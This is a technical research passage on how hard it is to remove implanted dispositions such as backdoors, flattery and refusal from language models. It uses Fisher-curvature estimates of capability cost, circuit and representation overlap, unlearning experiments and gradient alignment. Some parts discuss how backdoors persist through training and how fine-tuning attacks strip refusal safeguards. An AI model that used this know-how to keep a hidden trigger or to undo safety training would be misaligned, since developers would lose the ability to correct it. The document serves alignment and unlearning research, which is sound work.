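The capability loss from removing a disposition depends on more than its overlap with capabilities. It also grows with the square of c, the change in log-probability that removal requires. If a flattering reply leads the plain one by 30 units of log-probability, the developer has to close most of that gap before the model's behaviour changes much. With the same g and F, a gap of 60 would quadruple the loss. A disposition may therefore resist removal because training gave it a larger lead, rather than because it is more entangled. The loss is also smaller when g is longer, because the disposition then responds more strongly to small weight changes.

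### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Engineers solved a version of this problem decades ago in order to make networks smaller. Pruning means deleting weights, preferably the ones that the network can best do without. Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, proposed a method called Optimal Brain Surgeon, which deletes one weight and adjusts all the others to compensate. Deleting weight number q, whose value is w_q, requires a change d with e_q′d = −w_q, where e_q is a list with a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere. Hassibi and Stork minimise ½ d′Hd under this constraint, where H is the curvature matrix of the error, and get a minimum of

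w_q² / (2 [H⁻¹]_qq)

This is the capability cost with g = e_q, c = w_q, and H in place of F. Here the "disposition" is a single weight, and removing it means setting it to zero. Hassibi and Stork note that the constraint could be any plane in weight space, and that measuring error by KL divergence replaces H with the Fisher matrix. Hassibi, Stork and Wolff (1993) extended the method to general error measures in *Optimal Brain Surgeon*.

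Much of Optimal Brain Surgeon's success comes from its adjustments to the remaining weights. Hassibi and Stork trained a nine-weight network to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and then deleted one weight. One simpler method picked the smallest weight, and another used a formula that ignores interactions between weights. Both sometimes deleted the wrong weight, and further training could not bring the error back to zero. Optimal Brain Surgeon picked a correct weight from every starting point they tried, and its adjustments kept the error at zero without retraining.

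The off-diagonal entries of the matrix represent interactions between weights, and they can greatly change how much removing a disposition damages capabilities. Suppose F has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and 3 off it, and the disposition depends only on the first weight, so g = (1, 0). For c = 1, a calculation that ignores the off-diagonal entries gives a damage of 5. The full formula gives 0.5, because raising the second weight by 3 offsets most of the damage from lowering the first by 1. When a disposition depends on a single weight, ignoring interactions can overstate the damage but not understate it. Hassibi and Stork found strong interactions in every problem they investigated.

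The full Fisher matrix for a language model is too large to store, let alone invert. *The LLM Surgeon* (van der Ouderaa, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats each layer separately and approximates its part of the matrix with two much smaller matrices. The method can delete 20% to 30% of the rows and columns of the weight matrices in Llama-2-7B and several OPT models with negligible loss of performance.

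They also solve the problem with several constraints at once, which suits a disposition that shows up in different situations. Flattery about poems and flattery about business plans may have different gradients. If the gradients are the columns of a matrix G, and c is now the list of required reductions, the minimum cost is

½ c′(G′F⁻¹G)⁻¹c

Each added constraint rules out some of the possible weight changes, so it can make removal harder but never easier. Other things being equal, a disposition that appears in many unrelated situations should be harder to remove than a narrow one.

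### A model with two weights

Let F = diag(10, 1), so that the capability is ten times as sensitive to the first weight as to the second, and let c = 1. If the disposition depends only on the second weight, g = (0, 1) and removing it increases the capability loss by 0.5. If it depends only on the first, g = (1, 0) and the increase is 5.

Most dispositions will presumably depend on both kinds of weight. With g = (0.8, 0.6), the disposition depends more on the sensitive weight than on the other. Since g′F⁻¹g = 0.064 + 0.36 = 0.424, the minimum capability damage from removing it is 1.18, compared with 5 for a disposition that depends only on the sensitive weight. The least damaging change lowers the first weight by 0.19 and the second by 1.42. Moving straight along g would lower them by 0.8 and 0.6 and cause damage of 3.38, nearly three times as much, even though the total distance is shorter.

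Training can therefore avoid the shared part of a disposition by weakening it mainly through the weights that the capability doesn't need, while barely changing the others. The difficulty of removal also depends on which weights a developer can change. It would be 1.39 with only the second weight available and 7.81 with only the first. LoRA restricts the available changes in a similar way, so a disposition might look hard to remove because the trained correction can't reach the directions that would make removal easier.

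A disposition is hard to remove without damaging capabilities only if every direction that would weaken it also damages them substantially. Average curvature can hide a direction that does less damage. For g = (0.8, 0.6), the average curvature is 6.76, which is closer to the fully shared case (10) than to the unshared one (1), but the damage from removal depends on 1/(g′F⁻¹g), which is 2.36.

Large networks probably have many directions in which the weights can move with little damage to capabilities. Springer and colleagues cite evidence that curvature in neural networks typically concentrates in a few directions, with most of the others nearly flat. If the formula is taken at face value, almost any disposition can then be removed with little damage. Suppose F = diag(10, 0.001) and g = (0.995, 0.1), so that the disposition depends almost entirely on the sensitive weight. Moving along g does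 about 5 units of damage, but the least damaging route does only 0.05. That route moves the second weight by almost 10 units instead of 0.1, and the formula, which is an approximation for small steps, may be badly wrong over that distance.

Hassibi and Stork had a related difficulty. Before much pruning, H is usually so flat in some directions that it has no well-defined inverse. They added a small constant to its diagonal, which penalises large changes to the weights. An experimenter who computes how much capability is lost by removing a disposition will usually have to do the same, and should report the constant, because a larger one increases the estimated loss from changes in the flat directions.

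### Exposure to untargeted training

In untargeted training nobody is trying to change the disposition, so nobody is looking for the cheapest way to do it. Let p be the gradient of the new task's loss. A training step of size s changes the weights by −sp, and therefore changes the strength of the disposition by

−s g′p

The disposition weakens if g′p is positive and strengthens if g′p is negative. With g = (0.8, 0.6) again and a task with p = (−1, 0.2), g′p is −0.68, so each step strengthens the disposition by 0.68s. A task with the opposite gradient, (1, −0.2), weakens it by the same amount.

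Fisher overlap is identical for these two tasks. Each entry of a Fisher matrix is an average of products of two gradient entries, and reversing the sign of the whole gradient leaves every product the same. The estimated effect on capabilities is also the same, at 5.02s². A researcher who wants to know whether a task will strengthen or weaken a disposition has to compare the gradients themselves, which means estimating both from data.

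The table compares the three dispositions under both tasks.

| Gradient of the disposition | Capability cost (c = 1) | Change when p = (−1, 0.2) | Change when p = (1, −0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), unshared | 0.5 | −0.2s | +0.2s |
| (0.8, 0.6), partly shared | 1.18 | +0.68s | −0.68s |
| (1, 0), fully shared | 5 | +s | −s |

Removing the fully shared disposition reduces the model's capabilities ten times as much as removing the unshared one, but a training step on either task also moves it five times as far. Whether the shared disposition is more durable therefore depends on the task. If developers train the model on the task in the last column, the fully shared disposition will fade fastest.

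These tasks act mostly on the shared weight, and there is some reason to expect real tasks to do the same. Individual examples have large gradients on weights with high Fisher information. If the new task's examples have gradients similar in size and direction to those of the capability examples, the average of (g′p)² over single examples is g′Fg. The typical disturbance from one example is then about 1.0s for the unshared disposition, 2.6s for the partly shared one and 3.2s for the fully shared one. Overlap with capabilities therefore increases both the damage that careful removal does to capabilities and the size of accidental disturbances to the disposition.

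When a model trains on material it already knows well, the disturbances from different examples point in different directions and mostly cancel out. Training on a new skill disturbs the disposition in a consistent direction, so the effect accumulates. If that direction favours the disposition, the accumulated effect strengthens it, which may be what helped the backdoors that responded to explicit requests.

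Many experiments use untargeted training but also keep track of capability, as the study of 15 backdoors did. For these, cost and exposure combine into a single number. Reducing the disposition by c through steps along −p, when g′p is positive, costs about

c² p′Fp / (2 (g′p)²)

With g = (0.8, 0.6) and p = (1, −0.2), this comes to 10.9, compared with 1.18 for the route that minimizes it. A disposition can therefore look very durable on a curve from untargeted runs and still be easy to remove by training against it directly.

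### Whether the trainer defends capabilities

When removing a disposition would severely damage a model's capabilities, the prospect of that damage protects the disposition only if the trainer is unwilling to accept it. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, used this kind of damage to protect a model's refusal of harmful requests from someone fine-tuning it to comply. They trained Llama-2-7B so that the gradients from harmful and harmless examples point in opposing directions. Strong harmful fine-tuning then cut the model's average score on general benchmarks from about 51% to about 27%, which is close to guessing on some of them. Fine-tuning on ordinary tasks still worked about as well as before.

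It is debatable whether the refusals survived. After the strongest attacks, the model gave almost no harmful answers, but it produced strings of disconnected words rather than refusals. Measuring only how often it gave harmful answers would miss this. Compliance rates can also mislead, so *TamperBench* (2026) counts an attack on a model's safeguards as successful only if general capabilities largely survive. Without that condition, some models looked dangerous because they complied with harmful requests, although they had lost much of their ability to give harmful help.

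Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when the person fine-tuning the model tries to preserve its capabilities. With the strongest such effort, the benchmark average after the attack was 44.6%, compared with 42.7% with no effort. The harmfulness score rose from 3% to 9%, while an unprotected model scored 66%. So this trainer did not find an easy way around the coupling, but there may still be one. Wang and colleagues leave open whether attacks designed to keep capabilities would succeed, and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) later found such safeguards still vulnerable, with mixed effects on capabilities.

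Even a trainer who cares about capabilities may damage them more than necessary because of the training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best from each method. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

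To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues studied a small image network that had learned to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognise clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The digit task has many correct solutions, because any even digit counts as a right answer to a picture of a 4. They calculated which correct set of labels would keep the network's outputs closest to the original outputs in KL divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Across methods, KL divergence from the starting model accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. The size of the weight changes did not predict forgetting consistently.

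Finding the best labels is much the same problem as finding the capability cost, since both look for the smallest change in the model's outputs that produces the required behaviour. But Shenfeld and colleagues measured that change on the new task, whereas the capability cost is measured on capability prompts. They also studied models gaining skills rather than losing dispositions, and the advantage of reinforcement learning may not carry over. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding the better of its own responses. If a backdoored model misbehaves every time it sees the trigger, it gives no good response to reward, and the training may never begin to work.

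### Where the approximation fails

The formulas apply only to small steps, and there is some evidence that they work well at that scale. *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation* (2025) reports that when random noise is added to one block of weights at a time in Llama 3.1 8B, Fisher information predicts how far the model's outputs move. In the Gemma 3 models, however, it overestimated the effect for some early-layer blocks. Fine-tuning is a harder test because it keeps moving the weights in particular directions, and both g and F change along the way. Springer and colleagues argue that the Fisher matrix of the starting model describes only a tiny region around it, and that training can drift into sensitive directions it at first avoided.

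Lowering the learning rate slowed pirate training far more than it would have if g and p had stayed fixed, so the Llama backdoor experiments were outside the small-step range. An experimenter can reduce this problem by recomputing g and F after each short stretch of training, much as van der Ouderaa and colleagues re-estimate the curvature between rounds of pruning.

Adaptive optimisers do not move the weights along −p, so using −p can mispredict a disposition's exposure even when the steps are small. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so its first step moves every weight by about the same amount, whatever the size of the gradient. If p = (−1, 0.2) and a disposition has g = (0.6, 0.8), a plain gradient step strengthens the disposition by 0.44s, but Adam's first step weakens it by 0.2s. Saving the weights before and after a short stretch of training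 avoids this problem because it gives the actual change d, and g′d is the exposure whichever optimiser produced it.

The estimate of capability loss also assumes that the prompts used to compute F cover everything the developer wants to keep. As *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019) points out, the Fisher matrix depends on the data only through the inputs. If none of the capability prompts involves programming, for example, F may be close to zero in directions that programming depends on, and the formula will then assign almost no loss to a change that damages programming.

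A similar gap appears when the removal data never bring out the behaviour. The formula assumes that the developer can compute g, which for a backdoor requires knowing the trigger. A developer who doesn't know it has to train against other bad behaviour and hope that the two are related. In the two-weight model, suppose that this substitute behaviour depends only on the first weight and the backdoor only on the second. Lowering the first weight reduces capability by 5 and leaves the backdoor as strong as before. A developer who knew the trigger could have reduced the backdoor by as much as the substitute was reduced, with a capability loss of 0.5.

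## Shared features and circuits

Interpretability research can find which parts of a model produce the disposition and which produce the capability, so a researcher can compare them. Gradients and Fisher matrices describe how sensitive the model is to weight changes, but they don't identify these parts.

### Finding the parts that matter

The researcher first has to decide what counts as a part. Neurons and attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) are convenient because every model has a fixed set of them. Features are often easier to interpret, but researchers have to find them, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to express activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses one that describes each internal state of a 1.7-billion-parameter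 Qwen model with 50 features out of 32,768.

The researcher then runs the model on disposition prompts and capability prompts and records which parts are active. Activity alone is weak evidence, because a part can be active without affecting the output. In the Qwen model, refusals coincide with features for hedging, politeness, official language and apology. If these features cause the refusals, refusal shares many features with ordinary polite writing. But the paper tested the causal effect of only one feature, the one for a refusal's stock opening, so the others may only accompany refusals.

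Activation patching tests for a causal effect. The researcher chooses a number M that measures the behaviour, runs the model on a clean prompt, and replaces one activation a with the value it takes on a contrasting prompt:

effect(a) = M(clean prompt, with a replaced) − M(clean prompt)

For a backdoor, the clean prompt contains the trigger, the contrasting prompt omits it, and M can be the log-probability gap between the bad response and the good one. If replacing one neuron's activation cuts this gap from 30 to 18, the neuron's effect is −12. For arithmetic, the contrasting prompt could change a number in the problem, and M could be the log-probability of the original answer. If the task has no natural contrasting prompt, the researcher can set the activation to zero instead.

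Circuits also include the connections between components, called edges, and a model has too many to patch one by one. Edge attribution patching estimates all their effects from a single gradient. For each edge, it multiplies the change in the sending component's activation by the gradient of M at the receiving component. The estimate can be too low where the response is strongly nonlinear, so one variant averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

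### Calculating the overlap

Counting shared parts would give a neuron that barely matters the same weight as one that drives the behaviour. To avoid this, the researcher can divide the size of each part's effect by the total for that behaviour, so that the shares add up to 1. If part i has share aᵢ of the disposition and share bᵢ of the capability, a simple weighted score is

overlap = Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ)

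It is 0 if the two behaviours have no parts in common and 1 if they depend on the same parts in the same proportions.

Suppose a model has six relevant features, with these shares for flattery and two capabilities:

| Feature | Flattery | Mathematics | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| What the user believes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Sentence structure | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Following instructions | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
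| Arithmetic | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| French vocabulary | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The overlap between flattery and mathematics is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4. Mathematics and translation also overlap by 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so flattery is no more entangled with mathematics than translation, an unrelated capability, is. An unweighted count would have made flattery look more entangled, because flattery shares three of its five features with mathematics and translation shares only two.

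Almost any two behaviours will share the parts of the model that handle grammar and instructions, so an overlap score between a disposition and a capability means little unless it is compared with the scores for pairs of unrelated capabilities. Those scores will vary, so one pair is not enough. Ten unrelated capabilities give 45 pairs, which is enough to see whether the disposition's score is unusual.

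The researcher should also record whether each effect is positive or negative. Zeroing a feature might weaken flattery but improve mathematics. The two behaviours would then share the feature, but the sharing would make flattery easier to remove. Only parts that support both behaviours should therefore count towards the overlap.

The measured overlap also depends on the choice of autoencoder. A larger one may split a concept into several narrower features. Two behaviours that depend on the same concept can then appear to use different features, which lowers the measured overlap even though the model has not changed. The autoencoder may also miss much of what the model represents. The one for Qwen accounted for only half of the variation in the activations under study. A researcher should therefore use the same autoencoder for the disposition and the baseline pairs, and repeat the calculation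 on neurons or edges as a check.

### Refusal features

The best-known claim that a disposition shares features with general capabilities is about refusal. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests without retraining it. They asked the model for a manual on making Molotov cocktails and found fewer than 100 features active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped candidate features (fixed them at a high value) and chose the one that most consistently increased refusals on a sample of 250 prompts.

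| Intervention | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

(The refusal rates are for the WildGuard prompts. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.)

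O'Brien and colleagues found no benchmark questions that the steered model refused, so refusals did not explain its lower test scores. On MMLU, the model chose answer C far more often than any other. The team suggests that refusal features may be more deeply entangled with general capabilities than researchers had thought.

A control experiment by O'Brien and colleagues weakens this interpretation. When they clamped a feature that makes the model talk about Western philosophy, the test scores fell by as much or more. Most of the damage therefore probably comes from clamping itself, unless philosophy is also deeply entangled with mathematics. Holding a feature at a high value on every token may push the activations outside the range that later layers can handle. O'Brien and colleagues similarly attribute the damage to the limits of feature steering in general. They also found the same trade-off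 in Llama 3.1 8B, where clamping a refusal feature lowered GSM8K from 78.9% to 60.7%, but clamping itself may explain that drop too.

Later work suggests that the side effects of steering depend on how it is done. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) compared several interventions on a model's activations, including refusal steering, and found little or no loss on MMLU or GSM8K from any of them. The paper's own lightweight adapters lowered scores on coding and tool use, and variants of them raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts by 10 to 18 percentage points, about as much as refusal steering did.

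Very strong steering also makes refusal harder to measure. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compared a keyword-based refusal detector with an independent judge on 160 responses. At the highest steering strength, the two agreed only half the time because the model had begun to produce meaningless repetition. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares steering with a set of refusal features to steering with random sets of the same size and with random directions, which is a better baseline than a single unrelated feature. If the random sets damage capabilities as much as the refusal features do, the damage is not evidence of entanglement.

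All these experiments on capability loss amplify refusal, but the entanglement hypothesis is about removing a disposition. Amplifying a feature could ruin a model that would work well without that feature, so the more relevant test is to delete the feature and measure what else the model loses.

### Learning which parts to switch off

Patching one part at a time can miss redundant parts. If either of two neurons can produce a behaviour alone, removing just one has no effect, so both look unimportant. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, instead train a mask of ones and zeros that determines which neurons and attention heads to keep and which to switch off together.

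They studied facts such as the capital of France, which a model can recall in several tasks, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. For each combination of fact and task, they trained a mask to find a small set of parts that meets three conditions:

- Necessity: switching the parts off brings the model's performance on that fact and task down to chance.
- Sufficiency: if the prompt hides the subject ("What is the capital of xx?"), copying in the parts' activations from the original prompt restores the answer.
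- Specificity: neither intervention affects other facts in the same task, or the same fact in other tasks.

Such sets existed in all four models tested. In OLMo-2-7B, switching off the parts chosen for the official languages of countries cut accuracy on the target by 29% to 89%, depending on the task. Accuracy on other facts, and on the same fact in other tasks, fell by at most 8%.

Elhelo and colleagues turn the separation into an entanglement score:

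Ent = ⅓ [(1 − drop on the target) + average drop on other facts + average drop on other tasks]

The score is 0 when the mask eliminates the target and damages nothing else. Across 15 combinations of model and dataset, it averaged 0.21 for tasks where the model judges or chooses between given answers, and 0.11 for tasks where it produces an answer. True-or-false questions had the highest average, at 0.25.

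The same method could work for a disposition. The drop on the target would be the fall in the behaviour rate, and the other two terms would be the losses on the near and distant capability sets. Because the training searches for the least damaging set of parts, the result should be a closer estimate of the capability lost in removal than a simple count of shared parts. However, the method can only switch off whole neurons and heads, while weight training can change the model in many more ways.

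Averaging the three terms can give very different masks the same score. Suppose a mask reduces a disposition by 40% and damages nothing else. Its score is (0.6 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.2. A mask that eliminates the disposition but cuts both capability sets by 30% also scores (0 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.2. Reporting the terms separately distinguishes these cases. The small drop in the first case might mean that the disposition can't be separated from capabilities, or only that the mask training did not find all the relevant parts. Experimenters should also measure the drop relative to chance on multiple-choice tasks, because a model that has lost a fact will still guess correctly some of the time.

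These experiments also show that testing with one prompt format may not be enough. Elhelo and colleagues found that the same fact depended on largely different parts of the model in different tasks. They had forced the masks marking these parts not to overlap, but the masks barely overlapped even without this rule. When the researchers switched off the parts for one task, the model recovered much of its lost accuracy if it could reason step by step before answering, apparently by drawing on parts tied to other tasks. In one set of facts about landmarks, switching off a task's parts cut accuracy on direct answers by 20% to 72%, but accuracy with reasoning by only 12% to 30%.

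If dispositions work similarly, a model might use one set of parts to flatter in short answers and another in long reasoning. Overlap measured on short answers would then predict little about removal in general, and training on short answers alone might leave much of the flattery intact.

### Comparing representations

Some scores skip the search for parts and compare the model's activations on two sets of examples as a whole. If the activations form two well-separated clusters, the score is low, and if the clusters mix, it is high. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues defined a score of this kind in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, and later researchers call it the Variance Entanglement Score:

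ES = [ (1/|R|) Σ ‖φᵢ − μ_R‖² + (1/|S|) Σ ‖φⱼ − μ_S‖² ] / [ ½ (‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_S − μ‖²) ]

Here R is the set of examples to retain and S is the set to forget. The first sum runs over R and the second over S. Each φ is one example's activations just before the output layer, and μ_R, μ_S and μ are the averages of φ over R, over S and over both sets together. The numerator measures how spread out the activations are within each set, and the denominator measures how far apart the two sets' averages are.

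Suppose each example has a single activation. If the retain examples are at 0 and 2 and the forget examples at 4 and 6, each cluster has a variance of 1 and the centres are 1 and 5. The overall centre is 3, so ES = 2/4 = 0.5. If the forget examples move to 1 and 3, the clusters overlap and ES rises to 2/0.25 = 8.

The score has no natural scale. Zhao and colleagues built forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement. These scored about 310, 1,077 and 1,612 in a collection with 10 kinds of image, and about 964, 2,831 and 3,877 in one with 100 kinds. A score of about 1,000 therefore counted as medium in the first collection and low in the second. The score also depends on the relative size of the two sets being compared. If one is much larger, the overall centre moves close to that set's own centre, and the score is half what it would be with equal sets and the same clusters.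 Using equal numbers of disposition and capability examples avoids this problem.

High entanglement most harmed unlearning methods that train the model to mislabel the images it is meant to forget. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the wrong labels spread to retained images with similar activations.

A representation score can be high even when a disposition is easy to remove, because two behaviours can use the same features through different output pathways. Suppose a model has a feature that is active when the user seems to be a beginner, and uses it both to simplify its explanations and to flatter. If different weights in later layers produce the two behaviours, training could change the weights that lead to flattery and leave the explanations alone. A count of shared features would have the same problem, but a comparison of edges should detect that different edges lead from the feature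 to each behaviour.

The score can also be too low. Two behaviours may have well-separated activations in the last layer even though they share most of the weights in earlier layers. Backdoors are particularly prone to this error, because the deployment tag alone could separate the clusters if it appears in every disposition prompt and no capability prompt. Adding a harmless tag of similar length to the capability prompts would make the comparison fairer.

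### Six models with different degrees of separation

The best controlled test of entanglement so far examined language models' knowledge of biology rather than a disposition. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (September 2026), Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt trained six models with 254 million weights each on the same English Wikipedia articles. The training separated biology from other knowledge to different degrees across the models.

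In each layer, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. When separation was switched on, biology articles changed only the reserved weights. The researchers turned off the reserved parts for a random 10% of the non-biology articles, so the model had to learn to do without those parts. The other 90% trained the whole network as usual. One model trained without separation, and the others had it for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of training, or throughout.

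More separation training moved biology further from the rest on the Variance Entanglement Score and two other measures of distance between clusters. The largest jump was between the 40% and 60% models, so the six models behave more like two groups than like six evenly spaced points.

Wybitul and colleagues then used three methods to unlearn biology. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology articles while training on the other articles. Weight divergence regularisation trains only on the other articles while pushing the weights away from their starting values. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) scrambles the internal activations on biology articles and holds them steady on the rest. The researchers ran each method with four to six settings and five random seeds, and compared how much the loss on other subjects had risen when the biology loss had risen by 0.4.

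| Method | Cost to other knowledge in the most separated models | Cost to related subjects such as medicine and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping errors | Same ordering, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear ordering |

(The comparison is with the model that had no separation training.)

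The fourfold ratio for RMU reflects a small absolute difference, because the method did little damage to other knowledge. The 20% model also did about as well under RMU as the most separated ones. Separation had the weakest effect with weight divergence regularisation, the only method that never trains on biology. Separation may help more when training targets the knowledge to be removed, but three methods are too few to tell.

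The articles and unlearning methods were the same for all six models, so differences in the data cannot explain the result. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that the choice of unlearning data is at least as important as the choice of method, so it matters that the data were held constant. Earlier tests of entanglement varied the data or the method and kept the model fixed.

Wybitul and colleagues warn that they varied entanglement by changing the training procedure, which may have altered other properties of the models too. An obvious candidate is localisation, or how concentrated the biology knowledge is in a few weights, because the procedure was originally designed to concentrate it. Localisation is distinct from entanglement, since a model could store biology in a few weights that are also important for other subjects, or across many weights that matter only for biology.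 But the two properties probably changed together in these six models.

The experiment also does not show whether entangled dispositions last longer. It measured collateral damage at a fixed amount of forgetting, which indicates how much capability is lost in removal. It did not measure how well knowledge of biology survived a fixed amount of training, or how quickly it would have returned. The models learned biology throughout pre-training, from about 3.7% of the text, while developers usually implant a disposition in a short round of fine-tuning at the end. Researchers could use the same design to test a disposition by implanting it with different degrees of separation from the model's capabilities and then giving every model the same removal training.

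### Predicting which facts will resist removal

A measure that predicts resistance has to distinguish between items in the same model, because a developer usually has only one model to examine. Cheng, Chen and colleagues attempt this for single facts in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (January 2026). Their Circuit-guided Unlearning Difficulty score compares the circuit behind a fact with two reference circuits, one from facts that are easy to unlearn and one from facts that are hard. If the similarities are s_E and s_H, the score is

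CUD = (1 − s_E) / [(1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)]

A fact with s_E = 0.8 and s_H = 0.6 scores 0.2/0.6 = 0.33, so it should be fairly easy to remove. A score of 1 means a fact's circuit matches the hard reference exactly.

Cheng and colleagues tested CUD on invented author biographies. The benchmark's default set of facts to forget had an average unlearning score of 57.8 across four methods, where a higher score means more thorough forgetting. The average fell to 43.7 when they replaced the default set with facts that CUD rated as hard, and rose to 61.1 with easy facts. Performance on retained facts was also slightly worse after unlearning the hard set (64.3) than the default set (66.7). The entanglement hypothesis predicts both the hard facts' resistance to removal and the greater damage to retained facts.

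CUD doesn't measure overlap with capabilities, because it never compares a fact's circuit with the circuits for anything the developer wants to keep. The facts that were hard to unlearn also had circuits that used connections closer to the output and spread over many connections that few other facts used. Redundancy could therefore explain their resistance as well as overlap could, because unlearning has to disrupt more pathways to remove such a fact.

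The score also depends on earlier removal experiments. To build the reference circuits, Cheng and colleagues first ran unlearning and identified which facts disappeared and which stayed. Encouragingly, the resulting scores predicted the outcome of methods that had played no part in choosing those facts. But applying the approach to dispositions would first require a set of dispositions whose durability was already known. Another difficulty score, based on how much a fact's probability changes when the weights move slightly, had a correlation of −0.27 with CUD, so facts that scored as harder on one measure tended to score as slightly easier on the other.

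Shah, Hu and Le, in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, use a score that doesn't examine the model at all. They built networks of people, places and events from the Harry Potter books and from Wikipedia articles about US senators, linking entities that appear together. A prompt's score is

Σ (number of mentions) × 0.85^(steps to the nearest prominent entity)

A prompt that names Harry Potter and a minor character two steps away, once each, scores 1 + 0.72 = 1.72. The score depends on the wording of the prompt and the structure of the source text, and may or may not reflect shared features or circuits in the network.

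Before unlearning, higher-scoring prompts were more likely to elicit a correct answer in four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. One unlearning method, which retrains the model to give generic answers, reduced the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.33. The other, which directly raises the loss on the unwanted facts, made them negative.

To test whether the score itself mattered, Shah and colleagues rewrote 100 low-scoring and 100 high-scoring prompts in each domain. Raising the score of low-scoring prompts increased correct answers from 11% to 69% after the first method, but reduced them from 13% to 4% after the second. These changes fit the correlations, but raising the score usually means naming an additional person or event, which could also explain them by giving the model a hint or distracting it. Before the rewriting, high-scoring prompts were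 also at 37% correct after the second method and low-scoring ones at 13%, which is the opposite of the order the negative correlations imply.

Their best statistical model predicted correct answers on held-out prompts with an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This probably overstates how well it predicts resistance to removal. A third of the 28,800 responses came from models before any unlearning, and the predictor's inputs identified those responses, so it could gain accuracy just by giving them a higher probability of being correct.

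Both studies of individual facts suggest that a researcher should measure two overlaps separately. In Cheng and colleagues' circuits, the facts that were easy to remove shared a small set of heavily used connections. Similarly, under Shah and colleagues' second method, facts with more connections to other targets were easier to remove. For a model that flatters people about both poems and business plans, a researcher would measure how much the two kinds of flattery overlap with each other and how much each overlaps with useful skills. These overlaps could affect durability in opposite ways, so a single score that combines them might predict nothing.

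## Gradient alignment between disposition and capability losses

Gradient alignment compares the direction in which training on useful tasks pushes the weights with the direction that strengthens the disposition. This helps predict how a particular round of training will affect the disposition or the capability, whereas comparing circuits shows only which parts of the model they share.

### Taking the measurement

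Let g_D be the gradient of the disposition loss and g_K the gradient of the capability loss. A small training step of size s against g_K changes the disposition loss by about

−s g_D′g_K

If the inner product g_D′g_K is positive, learning the capability also lowers the disposition loss, so training reinforces the disposition. If it is negative, training erodes it. (The earlier two-weight example used the gradient of the disposition's strength, which points the opposite way, so its signs are reversed.) The cosine divides the inner product by the lengths of the two gradients, which puts it between −1 and 1:

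cos = g_D′g_K / (‖g_D‖ ‖g_K‖)

The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute both gradients at the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), using one batch of disposition examples and one of capability examples.
2. Calculate the inner product and the cosine for each layer.
3. Repeat with fresh batches to get an average and a spread.
4. Train on the capability data, save checkpoints along the way, and repeat the measurement at each one.

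The inner products of the layers add up to the inner product for the whole model, but the cosines do not. Suppose both gradients have length 10 in one layer, with a cosine of −0.1, and length 1 in another, with a cosine of 0.9. The inner products are −10 and 0.9, which sum to −9.1, so training would erode the disposition, even though the average cosine of 0.4 suggests reinforcement.

The simple disposition loss works badly for a firmly implanted backdoor because, once the model gives the bad response with probability near 1, its gradient is almost zero and the gradient's direction is mostly noise. The contrast C_D avoids this problem because it includes the log-probability of the good response, which still has a sizeable gradient.

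### Gradient length and the optimiser

Gradients with large norms dominate the inner product. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) selected training examples to improve a chosen skill. An example's gradient is an average over the tokens of its answer, and longer answers tend to have gradients with smaller norms. Ranking examples by inner product therefore favoured short answers, and the resulting models performed markedly worse. Xia and colleagues switched to the cosine, which ignores the norm. But the norm also determines how far a training step moves the disposition, so an experimenter should report both the inner product and the cosine.

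Because Adam rescales each weight's gradient, the raw gradient can give the wrong sign, as in the earlier example. LESS therefore replaces the training example's gradient with the update Γ that Adam would make, and keeps the raw gradient for the examples whose loss it wants to predict. It then sums over checkpoints, weighting each by its learning rate η:

influence = Σ ηᵢ cos(∇ℓ(target), Γᵢ(training example))

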